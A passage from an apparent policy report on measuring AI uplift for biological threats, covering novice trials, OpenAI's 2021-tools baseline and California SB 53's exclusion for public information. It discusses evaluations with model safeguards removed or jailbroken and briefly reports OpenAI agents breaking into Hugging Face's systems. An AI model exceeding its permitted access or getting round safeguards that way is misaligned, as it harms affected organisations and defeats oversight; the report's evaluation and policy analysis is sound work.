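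Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet-only group and 40.4% of the others to finish. Because so few did, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of success. Like RAND's study, the trial had low statistical power, but this was because the work was unexpectedly hard, not because there were few participants.

The team also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimated that access to an AI model makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated chance that AI access helped at all was 85.5%. The team chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison would have been in a larger trial.

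If a 1.42-fold gain applied independently to each of the three core tasks, the gain for the whole sequence would be 1.42³, or about 2.9, but in the pooled analysis it was only 1.32. People who succeed at one task often succeed at the next, and the models, which often got the genetic sequences and supplies wrong, did not improve the success rate for assembling DNA. Participants with models asked for their first materials sooner than the internet-only group, but did not ask for the right ones any sooner.

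The models were more useful for growing cells. Participants who had them succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in final success rates was just short of statistical significance among all participants, but was significant among those who attended nearly every session. Unlike OpenAI, the team did not correct for testing several tasks, so the significant result needs some caution. Participants with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the team tracked within the tasks.

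Perhaps the most surprising result is that more than half of the internet-only group learned to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth without a teacher, although this work depends partly on tacit knowledge. A search baseline that counted only written pages would have left out YouTube, which both groups named as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

### Novices answering questions at a computer

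*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gave a very different impression. The study tested 57 novices on eight sets of difficult biology problems that could all be done at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered the written questions, alternating between using models and having only the internet. Another 47, who could program, did the coding tasks, each in just one of those conditions.

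Novices with models were "4.16× more accurate" (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times as high, but most answers were still wrong.

The internet-only novices found many of the questions almost impossible. On the Virology Capabilities Test, they scored 5.1%, while novices with models scored 27.7%. Their scores hardly improved as they spent longer on most problems, so the usual assumption that more time raises a search baseline may be wrong for novices. One of them wrote that the sources were far too complex to understand and that a model could have simplified them. This suggests that novices had trouble understanding the right pages as well as finding them.

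On one task, the organisers gave everyone the key scientific paper. Participants with only the internet scored 58.2%, slightly higher than the 53.4% scored by those with models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that providing the paper removed much of the models' advantage, because participants no longer had to search for it. That would fit the view that much of a model's benefit comes from finding and choosing sources. But only about 15 people did the task, and their instructions accidentally left out a required part, so the result is only suggestive.

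Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The novices scored 27.7% against the experts' 22.2% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 41.3% against 31.0% on a test about handling human pathogens. The experts did better on the test of general molecular biology lab techniques, scoring 32.5% against the novices' 25.3%.

However, experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question, while novices had up to an hour and a half. The comparison still shows that a novice with a model can produce better answers than an expert working quickly, which was probably not true a few years earlier. It doesn't show what the expert would have scored with equal time.

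Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices with access to models scored 25.3%. Some of the difference may come from how the novices used the models, since a person who cannot judge an answer may reject a correct one or fail to ask the right question.

### How both results can be right

Zhang and colleagues measured whether people could answer questions, while Hong and colleagues measured whether they could complete a physical procedure. A model can write most of an answer itself, but in a laboratory it can only advise someone who has to pipette accurately, avoid contamination and recognise unhealthy cells.

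Suppose a beginner understands what to do 80% of the time and has the manual skill to do it 60% of the time. If the two are independent, the beginner succeeds 48% of the time. A perfect adviser would raise success only to 60%, or 1.25 times the original rate, because the adviser would not improve the beginner's manual skill. The same adviser might multiply the beginner's score on a written test several times.

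The baselines differed just as much. Novices with only the internet got about 5% of the computer-based problems right, so a model could have multiplied the success rate by up to about 20. In the laboratory, 55% of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have multiplied the rate by only 1.8. A large ratio was also possible on the hardest laboratory tasks, but too few people succeeded to measure it precisely.

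The internet also offered different kinds of help for the laboratory tasks and the test. The laboratory tasks used standard techniques, such as handling cells, that many people teach online, including in videos. The test questions were unpublished, so no video explained how to answer them, and some had been written specifically to defeat search.

The two headline numbers are on different scales, because 4.16 is an odds ratio and 1.42 is a ratio of success rates. Converted to a ratio of success rates, 4.16 becomes about 3.5. The gap is still large, but smaller than the difference between the headline numbers.

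The laboratory result is closer to the outcome that matters to someone worried about an attack, but it covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, and they did not ask participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. The models also date from mid-2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case.

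### Anthropic's acquisition trial

Anthropic ran a trial on an earlier stage of an attack, planning how to acquire a biological weapon. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, describes the design. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan. One group had only basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

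In this trial, Claude Opus 4 fell short of Anthropic's fivefold threshold. Plans made with the model scored about 63%, or 2.53 times the internet-only group's 25%.

That ratio depended heavily on a few people in the internet-only group. If that group's average had been 15%, the ratio would have been 4.2 with the other group's plans unchanged. At just under 13%, the ratio would have reached the threshold of five, doubling the model's measured danger even though its users had done no better. A change of 12 percentage points in the average of 8 to 10 people could easily come from who happened to be in the group.

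A threshold based on the difference would be less sensitive to the baseline. The same change would raise the difference by about a third, from 38 points to about 50. Anthropic did not rely on the ratio alone. According to Zhang and colleagues, the uplift in these trials contributed to its decision to put level 3 protections on Claude Opus 4.

Two days of "basic internet resources" is a much weaker baseline than the 240 hours available to each of RAND's teams. An amateur who has just begun researching the subject might resemble Anthropic's internet-only group. A determined group with months to prepare would probably score higher than that group, even without a model.

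### Keeping AI out of the internet-only group

An internet-only group is useful as a baseline only if its members work without AI. This was fairly easy to ensure in 2023, when people mostly had to visit a chatbot to get AI help. Search engines now put AI-written answers above their results, so a participant can get help from a model without intending to.

The two 2026 trials used different methods to keep the control group from using AI. Hong and colleagues used firewalls on the laptops and the network. Zhang and colleagues told participants to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI overviews. They also logged use of the models on their own platform, but could not rule out that someone had opened a chatbot elsewhere. They thought cheating unlikely because most participants who answered the written questions worked on site for an hourly wage and gained nothing from a higher score.

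The laboratory trial did not completely block AI use in the internet-only group. In a survey, 4 of the group's 76 people admitted using AI at least once, 65 said they never had, and 7 gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change any conclusion. If all seven who gave no answer had also used AI, the share of the group that used it would be 14%.

That kind of leak makes uplift look smaller, because some of the baseline group also benefits from the model. If 14% of the internet-only group had got the model's full benefit, a true difference of 15.9 percentage points would have shown up as the 13.6 points that the trial measured for growing cells. The real distortion was probably much smaller, since those who admitted using AI did so only occasionally. But participants may have under-reported their use, and the temptation probably grew during the trial. By the final week, the internet-only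 group had become more convinced that a model would have helped them, although the group with a model had become less convinced that it did.

Firewalls also can't filter out web pages that people wrote with a chatbot, so a trial run today cannot fully recreate the earlier web.

Organisers can also exclude things that a real searcher could use. A few of Zhang and colleagues' participants found test questions posted in full online, and the organisers asked them not to look at the answers. That was necessary for a fair test, but it kept the group from using everything on the internet. Hong and colleagues' ban on posting and email matters more, because a real beginner could ask a stranger on a forum why their cells keep dying. In the trial, only participants with a model could ask for help, so part of the measured uplift may come from being able to ask questions at all.

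The ban on asking other people is realistic for someone planning a crime, who might avoid asking strangers in case they became suspicious. It makes the baseline too weak for a student or hobbyist.

### Which models could refuse

A trial is most informative about jailbroken answers if the participants had to jailbreak the model themselves. Most of these trials instead gave participants a model with some or all of its safeguards already off.

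| Trial | Who had only the internet | What they had to do | Safeguards on the models in the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Four teams of three researchers | Write an attack plan | Every team received guidance on jailbreaking |
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 25 experts and 25 students | Write answers about stages of a threat | Experts used a research version that did not refuse |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A group of 8 to 10 people | Write an acquisition plan | Removed |
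| Laboratory trial, 2026 | 76 novices | Carry out harmless procedures | Safety classifiers off |
| Computer-based study, 2026 | Novices | Answer test questions and write code | In place |

Safety classifiers are separate programs that check a conversation for dangerous content. Turning them off does not undo a model's own training to refuse, so it is unclear how often the models in the laboratory trial still refused requests. Refusals were probably rare because the tasks were ordinary laboratory work.

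The computer-based study makes the strongest claim about safeguards. According to its abstract, 89.6% of participants with models "reported little difficulty" getting information relevant to misuse. That wording overstates the evidence. After each task, participants wrote free-form notes in reply to suggested questions that did not specifically mention refusals. A language model then searched the notes for signs that a participant had struggled with safeguards. The 89.6% are the participants whose notes contained no such sign, so the figure includes anyone who met a refusal and didn't mention it.

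The coding also looks unreliable. Another category, "LLM refusal", appears for 24.7% of people with models and 22.1% of the internet-only group, who had no model to refuse them. Either the language model made many coding mistakes or the category means something broader than its name suggests. The percentages for people with models also fit a total of 77 cases, but the study had only 57 participants, so some people probably count more than once.

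Safeguards had an effect elsewhere in the same study. When the researchers gave one virology task directly to four models, two refused most or all of the requests. So the novices' apparent ease may depend partly on which models they chose and how they phrased their questions. Most of the questions also came from scientific tests and did not state a harmful purpose, so a model had less reason to refuse them than the openly malicious requests in the 2023 hackathon.

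Trials with safeguards removed are best read as showing what someone could gain from a jailbroken model if the jailbreak did no damage to its answers. Nikolić and colleagues found that some jailbreaks do almost no damage, while others ruin the model's accuracy. In Anthropic's trial, users with Claude scored 63% and the internet-only group scored 25%, so the Claude users' score would have had to fall by about 60% to erase their advantage.

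## OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021

The organisers of the 2026 trials blocked AI tools because today's web is full of them. Since April 2025, OpenAI has dealt with the same problem by defining dangerous help in biology and chemistry relative to the tools available in 2021, the year before it released ChatGPT.

### What "High" requires

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy on AI capabilities that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" threshold must have strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI judges that assistance relative to "unlimited access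 to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field.

"Unlimited access" makes the baseline strong, since the imagined novice can presumably use any paid journal or database. It is unclear whether the phrase also means unlimited time. The tools of 2021 also included some AI, since programmers could already use GPT-3, a much weaker predecessor of today's chatbots.

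OpenAI uses a related test to decide which dangers to track. The outcome must be "net new", meaning that existing tools without frontier AI could not produce it at that scale, for that cost or in the hands of that kind of attacker. A weapon that governments built decades ago can count as net new if AI lets a lone novice build it. This test mentions 2021 only as an example date, while the High threshold includes that year in its definition.

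The threshold applies to what a model can do without refusals, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a capable attacker could extract. It counts resistance to jailbreaks separately, as a safeguard. A High rating therefore rests on the same assumption as the trials with safeguards removed, that a jailbreak does not make the model less capable.

The definition does not specify what share of novices the model must help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post on the 2025 changes, points out that it could be anything from 0.01% to 100%. If 100,000 novices tried, between 10 and 100,000 would succeed. At the lower rate, a trial would need about 10,000 participants to produce one success on average, so the choice of rate also determines whether anyone could test the threshold directly.

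### What changed from the 2023 beta

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of the framework as a beta in December 2023, with no date in its comparison.

| | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Low, medium, high and critical | High and Critical |
| Stated comparison | "Existing resources", such as textbooks and search engines, at the low level | Tools available in 2021, at the High level |
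| Who gets the help at the high level | Anyone with basic training, or an expert developing a new kind of threat | Novices creating known threats |
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Chemical and biological |

In the beta, a model was low risk if its information was about as useful as existing resources. It was high risk if it gave people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance", presumably compared with those resources. Existing resources change, so a model no better than a 2026 search engine could have counted as low risk even if that search engine was far more helpful than one from 2021.

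The beta's medium level covered meaningful help to experts. OpenAI justified this level partly by saying that models might let users learn critical information faster than existing resources did, so saving time mattered even if the facts were public. The company dropped the low and medium levels in 2025, saying they had played no part in running the policy. Under the remaining High threshold, saved time matters only if it enables a novice to create a threat.

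OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for further research. It acknowledged that basic information on nuclear weapon design is public, but said that building a working weapon requires classified expertise, special equipment and fissile material. The three physicists at Livermore had designed a weapon on paper but had not built one.

### Whether the wording survived 2026

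OpenAI announced two sets of changes to its rules in 2026, and neither appears to have removed the comparison with 2021. In May it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union. Its middle tier for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks repeats the High threshold almost word for word, including the year. When announcing the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

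The August announcement went further. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the company thought that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), more cautiously promised to "evolve" it. The changes described in the post concern monitoring, alignment and security during training, and include no new threshold for biology.

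OpenAI continued to use the old framework during the autumn. In September it explained Astra's rating by referring to the Critical cybersecurity threshold from 2025. On 30 October it rated a new biology model, GPT-Rosalind-6, as High in biological and chemical risk, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by late November, so the 2021 wording probably still stands, though the promised revision could change it.

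The May document includes an undated comparison as well as the dated one. Its lowest tier includes models with "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines". Suppose a search engine's AI summary now explains a procedure that no novice could have worked out in 2021. A model that gives the same explanation fits the lowest tier because it has little advantage over today's search engines, but it may also fit the middle tier if it gives meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. A cautious evaluator would apply the higher tier.

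The examples in the two tiers are also relevant to whether assembling public facts counts as added help. OpenAI's lowest tier includes collecting public information within one field. The middle tier covers detailed help that is like talking to an expert and that a non-specialist would struggle to get from the open internet or manuals.

### Why the comparison needs a date

If the baseline had no fixed date, the spread of AI would itself lower the measured uplift. Suppose a novice has a 5% chance of completing some task with the search engines of 2021. With the search engines of 2026, which return AI summaries and pages written with chatbots, the chance is 15%. With a new model, it is 18%. The model's uplift is 3 percentage points over 2026 search and 13 points over 2021 search. AI also supplied the 10-point difference, but with an undated baseline it counts as part of the web. If the search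 engine ran the same model as the chatbot, the measured uplift could fall to zero no matter how dangerous the model was.

A California statute addresses this without a date, by requiring a public source "other than a foundation model". OpenAI's choice of date depends on the danger. For AI systems that speed up AI research, it compares the help with what its researchers could do in 2024. For cybersecurity it gives no date, and a model can be rated High for removing "existing bottlenecks" to large attacks. Read literally, that test could exclude a model because an earlier model had already removed the bottleneck. OpenAI has not applied the test that leniently to its own models. It rated all three GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity in July 2026, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

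### Test scores in place of the comparison

To rate a model, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", which are scores on automated tests that suggest the model may have crossed the line. An internal committee then weighs all the evidence. OpenAI does not decide each rating by measuring what novices achieve with the tools of 2021.

GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses less. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Infobae reports, it refused 9.4% of questions and answered 78.3% correctly, while Astra refused 29.2% and answered 63.3% correctly. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer to estimate abilities that safety training might mask. With this adjustment, GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0%, above the indicative threshold of 80%, and exceeded the thresholds on three of four tests.

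The comparison with a novice in 2021 rests entirely on somebody's judgement that a model scoring 80% might give such a novice meaningful help. The 80% figure doesn't rise when search engines improve, so it works like a fixed baseline, but it is only as reliable as that judgement.

Like Epoch AI, OpenAI considers some tests better at ruling out a dangerous capability than at establishing one. In August 2025, as a precaution, OpenAI treated its main GPT-5 reasoning model as High, as it had with ChatGPT Agent, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help novices. A High rating may therefore mean only that OpenAI could not confidently rule out an uplift over 2021, not that anyone has measured one.

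Newer tests can lack even an indicative score. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a simulation in which a model had to plan and carry out several weeks of lab work on three harmless organisms. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift" on this task.

### The cost of a fixed date

Blocking AI tools, as the laboratory trial did, still leaves the control group with five more years of papers, videos and forum posts than a novice had in 2021, so the measured uplift is too small. A time limit has the opposite effect, because OpenAI's definition assumes unlimited access while a trial stops after a few weeks. The two errors might cancel out, but checking would require access to the internet as it was in 2021.

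A web archive solves only part of the problem, because it contains many old pages but not the search engine that ranked them or the forum members who would have answered questions. The volunteers have changed too. Blocking chatbots doesn't remove the basic biology a volunteer has already learned from one, and volunteers who have relied on AI summaries for years may have become worse at searching.

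Experts can sometimes judge what was public without recreating the old web. OpenAI asked two leading specialists in pandemic science to try to draw sensitive, non-public information out of a version of GPT-6.2 without safeguards, using simple, open-ended prompts. Turner quotes their conclusion that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into new threats. This is a direct way to look for knowledge missing from public sources, but it depends on two people's judgement, and OpenAI withheld the details for safety. The exercise also concerned new ideas more than the known threats covered by the High threshold for novices.

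Even comparisons between current models can mislead when the models use different tools. According to Infobae, OpenAI lowered GPT-6 Astra's score on one outside biology test from 61.6% to 59.2% because Astra had used web search and the models it was compared with had not. The correction was small, but possible only because someone could rerun the test without search, whereas an evaluator cannot rerun one with the tools of 2021.

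A fixed threshold also becomes less informative as models improve. OpenAI rates all three GPT-5.6 models High in biology and chemistry, from the flagship Sol to Luna, the fastest and cheapest. The rating still triggers safeguards, but it can't show which model would add the most danger if the other two were already available.

### The gpt-oss models and today's baseline

OpenAI used a more recent baseline when it released two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. In the accompanying model card, the company asked two questions about the larger model.

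OpenAI first tested whether an attacker could train the model up to the High threshold. Its staff played the attacker and retrained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model still did not reach High in either field.

OpenAI then asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models. It ran its biology tests on other open models. On most of the tests, at least one existing model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b, so the company concluded that a significant advance was unlikely.

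Only the first question depends on the tools of 2021. The second uses August 2025 as its baseline, including every model that people could already download. If OpenAI was wrong about the High threshold, the second answer would show at most that others had released something similar, not that the capability was safe to release. The wording "at or near" on "most" tests also allows for some advance.

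The Preparedness Framework already combined the two baselines. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A separate clause lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. The clause affects the safeguards, so a model could still be High by the standard of 2021 but need less protection because of a rival's release in 2026.

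Being "more protective" is a weak requirement by itself. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of dangerous attempts and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 51% and remain more protective, but 490 of every 1,000 attempts would then get through instead of 50. Whether the extra 440 increase the overall risk depends on how many of those attempts would otherwise have succeeded with the rival's model.

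It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used this clause. OpenAI may find it difficult to confirm a rival's safeguards, since it complains in *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. Open-weight models are easier to check because anyone can download and test them, so the clause is easiest to use against these releases, which no later agreement can withdraw.

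### Seven increases of ten percent

The "boiling frog" problem with moving baselines compounds when developers set the limit as a percentage. Suppose they consider a release acceptable if it adds no more than 10% to the last accepted level of risk, and each release uses the full allowance. Seven releases nearly double the original level:

1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95

| Releases | Increase over the last accepted level | Risk compared with the original level |
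|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.10 times |
| 3 | 10% | 1.33 times |
| 7 | 10% | 1.95 times |
| 14 | 10% | 3.80 times |
| 25 | 10% | 10.8 times |

This is a ratchet because every accepted increase becomes part of the next baseline. The seven releases could come from seven companies, and each could truthfully say it had added only 10%. No one would notice the doubling without a record of the original figure.

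Ordinary tests may also miss a step of this size. If one model answers 60% of 350 questions correctly and its successor answers 66%, the successor's score is 10% higher, but a simple significance test that treats the two sets of answers as independent would not rule out chance at the usual 5% level. An evaluator could reasonably call the two models similar, and another evaluator could say the same about the next model.

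The example assumes that every release adds 10% to the best capability available. Seven releases that only match an existing model would add nothing. A cumulative limit would distinguish the two situations. If the limit were 50% above the original level, four increases of 10% would be acceptable (1.46 times the original level) and a fifth would not (1.61 times), while any number of matching releases could be allowed.

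### When people can already download the same help

Defenders of the moving baseline reply that withholding what people can already download protects nobody. Suppose a downloadable model gives a novice a 10% chance of success at some harmful task. If a second developer withholds an equally capable model, the chance is still 10%, because an attacker needs only one of them, but researchers and small companies lose the benefits of the second model. On this view, comparing the second model with the tools of 2021 doesn't help its developer decide whether to release it, because withholding it can't restore the conditions of that year.

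This argument is strong for exact equivalents, but a model that raises the chance of success from 10% to 11% is not an exact equivalent. Withholding it would prevent one extra success among every 100 people who try. Models with equal test scores can also differ in access, since one that runs on a home computer will reach more people than one that needs a server.

The argument is weaker for jailbreaks of hosted chatbots, which run on the developer's computers. Some people who would type a harmful request into a chatbot would not install an open model and remove its refusals, so blocking the request may still stop them. More determined people would switch to an open model, and the developer could no longer notice them and close their accounts.

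The reply also can't justify the first release at a new level of danger, because no downloadable equivalent exists yet. The developer of that first model needs another baseline, such as the tools of 2021. But once the model is out, later developers can point to it, and being more cautious would lose them users while the first model stayed available. OpenAI argues for shared standards partly so that more cautious developers are not at a disadvantage. These standards would have to cover open-weight developers too, since a single release outside them would let everyone else make the same reply.

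## California's exclusion for publicly accessible information

OpenAI chose 2021 as its baseline and can change it, but California wrote a comparison with public sources into law in September 2025, in SB 53. The law's duties concern "catastrophic risk" and do not cover risks from a model's output when the public can already get the same information "in a substantially similar form" without using a foundation model. A foundation model is one trained on broad data for general use, which describes nearly every chatbot. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is an unofficial copy of the law in an archive of AI laws, and the law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the exclusion in the same words.

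### Where the definition does its work

Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or the model evading control.

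The exclusion covers only information, so it matters mainly for advice about weapons. If a model broke into a power company's network by itself, the danger would come from its actions, and it would matter little whether a hacking guide was publicly available.

SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue count as large and have additional duties.

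| Duty | Who has it | Effect of excluding a risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks | Large developers | The framework need not cover the risk |
| Summarise risk assessments when releasing a model | Large developers | The summary may omit the risk |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | The summary may omit the risk |
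| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All covered developers | This rule may not reach statements about the risk |
| Report critical safety incidents | All covered developers | Harm from the risk need not be reported as a catastrophic risk that came about |

SB 53 doesn't ban harmful answers, and a successful jailbreak is not in itself a critical safety incident, though it could lead to one if somebody used the answer. If an attacker used a jailbroken model's advice to kill 60 people, the developer would normally have to report this within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives were still in imminent danger. But if the same advice was already public in a similar form, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, had come about.

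That gives the developer a reason to look for a matching page. Unlike the attacker, it could search with the finished answer in hand.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

The exclusion had a predecessor in SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* analyses an early version of the bill, which covered harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without one of the largest models. That test was close to a measure of uplift because it concerned how much harder the task would be without the model.

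The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in August 2024, had a separate exclusion for harms from information "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person". *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to an earlier draft, explains that the bill covered only marginal risks, "not bioweapon cookbooks that are easily googleable". The exclusion mattered more in SB 1047 because the bill would have prohibited companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

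Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them. He then convened a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that lawmakers focus on marginal risk, meaning whether the models pose risks beyond those of earlier technologies such as search engines.

SB 53 did not yet exclude publicly accessible information in July 2025, when the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) analysed the bill for legislators. In letters that the committee reproduced, the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups complained that the definition of catastrophic risk covered dangers that already existed. They wanted it to leave out "publicly available data", among other things, and called adopting the experts' marginal risk standard critical. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry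 association, called the definition vague and warned that companies might face liability for what a model could enable rather than what it had done.

The exclusion was in the text by 5 September. The committee's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists it among several changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The committee doesn't credit a specific letter, but the trade groups' July request is the closest match. The supporters' letters it reproduced, including one from Anthropic, do not discuss the exclusion.

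| Version | How public the information must be | How closely it must match | AI sources that don't count |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, August 2024 | "Reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" | Not stated | The largest models and versions derived from them |
| SB 53, 8 July 2025 | No exclusion | No exclusion | No exclusion |
| SB 53 as enacted | "Publicly accessible" | "In a substantially similar form" | All foundation models |

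Dropping the reference to an ordinary person makes it easier to call information public, while the change in the last column makes it harder. Under SB 1047, a developer might have argued that information was already available because a small model that anyone could download provided it. SB 53 rules out this argument, so one company's open release can't excuse another company's risk. This makes the "boiling frog" problem much smaller than it is with a baseline that includes competitors' models.

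The exclusion requires a source other than a foundation model, but that doesn't completely prevent chatbot answers from counting as public information, because people post them on websites. Read literally, a website is such a source even if a chatbot wrote the page. A court might instead ask where the information first came from. If it took the literal view, every jailbroken answer posted online would widen the exclusion a little.

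### Why this is not quite a marginal risk test

Marginal risk is a matter of degree, while the exclusion either applies to a piece of information or doesn't, so the exclusion doesn't always track how much risk a model adds. If a model repeats an obscure but public manual to thousands of people who would never have found it, the exclusion probably applies even though the model has added risk. A personal plan that someone could easily have written themselves adds almost no risk, but the exclusion may not apply to it because nobody has published a similar plan.

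The committee seems to have seen assembling public information as part of the danger. In both analyses, it contrasted a search engine, which might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, with a model that can "synthesize that information" and guide the user through making one. Because this passage stayed in the September analysis alongside the new exclusion, it is harder to argue that lawmakers meant to exclude everything built from public facts. But the committee's example is a previously unknown pathogen, which no public source would describe how to make. This leaves unclear whether the exclusion applies when a model assembles instructions for something already known.

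### What the words might cover

The readings that follow are analysis, not settled law.

"Publicly accessible" most naturally means that a member of the public can get the information, whether or not they would find it. HarmBench's searcher had ten minutes, but SB 53 sets no time limit, so a page that takes a month to find could still count. The definition also doesn't mention skill or language, so a German technical report is accessible to anyone who can download it, even if they can't read it.

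The exclusion probably covers information in public libraries, since anyone can walk in. It is less certain to cover journals that charge for access. Twenty articles at $40 each would cost $800, which a funded group could pay far more easily than a curious teenager. A developer could reasonably argue that a journal is as public as a book in a shop. An opponent could reply that most people don't have a university subscription. The phrase "ordinary person" in SB 1047 would have strengthened the opponent's argument.

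A forum that anyone can join in a minute looks public, but one that requires existing members to vouch for newcomers does not. A stolen document on an open website is harder to classify, because the public can reach it but lawmakers may not have wanted a leak to remove a developer's duties.

The word "form" matters more. Lawmakers could have excluded all publicly accessible information, as SB 1047 essentially did. Courts usually try to give every word in a statute some effect, which suggests that the exclusion doesn't apply just because the same facts can be found somewhere. On this reading, form includes the order, detail and selection of the facts. The US government made a related argument about compilations in the 1979 hydrogen bomb case.

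A developer could answer that "substantially similar" only keeps trivial differences from mattering. A model rarely repeats a page word for word, and without some tolerance a light paraphrase would fall outside the exclusion. The developer could add that the comparison concerns "information", not answers, so each fact in an answer needs its own match. The wording allows both readings. The committee's synopsis doesn't settle the question, since it uses a slightly different phrase, "substantially the same form".

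The definition also doesn't specify who has to prove that a public source exists. Courts often expect the party relying on an exception to prove that it applies, which would put the burden on the developer. But the state has to show that the developer neglected a catastrophic risk, and the developer could argue that a risk is catastrophic only if no public source exists. If a court agreed, the state would have to prove that there is no such source, which is very difficult.

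In practice, the developer is the first to decide whether the exclusion applies. It writes the framework, chooses its own thresholds and assesses its own models. OpenAI's thresholds, for example, refer to the tools available in 2021. Earlier drafts of the law required independent audits from 2030, but the amendments that added the exclusion removed this requirement. A developer may redact published documents to protect public safety, and a list of sources that match a dangerous answer would be an obvious thing to redact. It must keep the unredacted version for five years, so an investigator might be able to check the comparison later.

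### Three invented answers

Suppose a jailbroken model gives three answers about a weapon, each of which would otherwise meet the definition of catastrophic risk.

The exclusion almost certainly applies to the first answer, which closely follows a passage in a textbook that university libraries hold. The facts, their order and the level of detail all match, and the book is not a foundation model. Under the definition, it doesn't matter whether the developer trained the model to refuse the request or how much time the user saved by not going to the library. The exclusion would be in doubt mainly if only a few restricted collections had a copy of the book.

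In the second answer, the model draws on twenty published papers to compare several methods and ranks them for someone with limited equipment. Suppose an evaluator splits the answer into 40 statements and finds 38 of them in the papers. The other two identify the best method and explain why. A developer that counts matching statements would call the answer 95% public. But the remaining 5% may be what the user needed, since the papers gave them no way to choose between the methods.

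If a court compared the answer as a whole, the exclusion would probably not apply, because nobody had published a similar ranking. The court could also take a middle position. Since the ranking is itself information, it could treat the 38 statements as public and ask only what risk the other two add. This approach is closest to the experts' idea of marginal risk and fits the wording reasonably well. The result could change as soon as a journal published a review article with the same ranking, because the exclusion has no fixed date.

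The exclusion is weakest for the third user, who has already tried a procedure and failed at one step. They describe what they did and what they saw, and the model identifies the likely mistake and suggests a correction. A public troubleshooting guide might list the same mistake among a dozen possible causes, but most of the model's help is in connecting that cause to this user's description, which the guide wouldn't do. Even expert virologists with internet access did poorly on problems of this kind in the Virology Capabilities Test.

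| Invented answer | If each fact needs its own match | If the whole answer needs a match |
|---|---|---|
| Near copy of a textbook passage | Excluded | Excluded |
| Ranked plan from twenty papers | Excluded, except for the ranking | Not excluded, unless a similar review exists |
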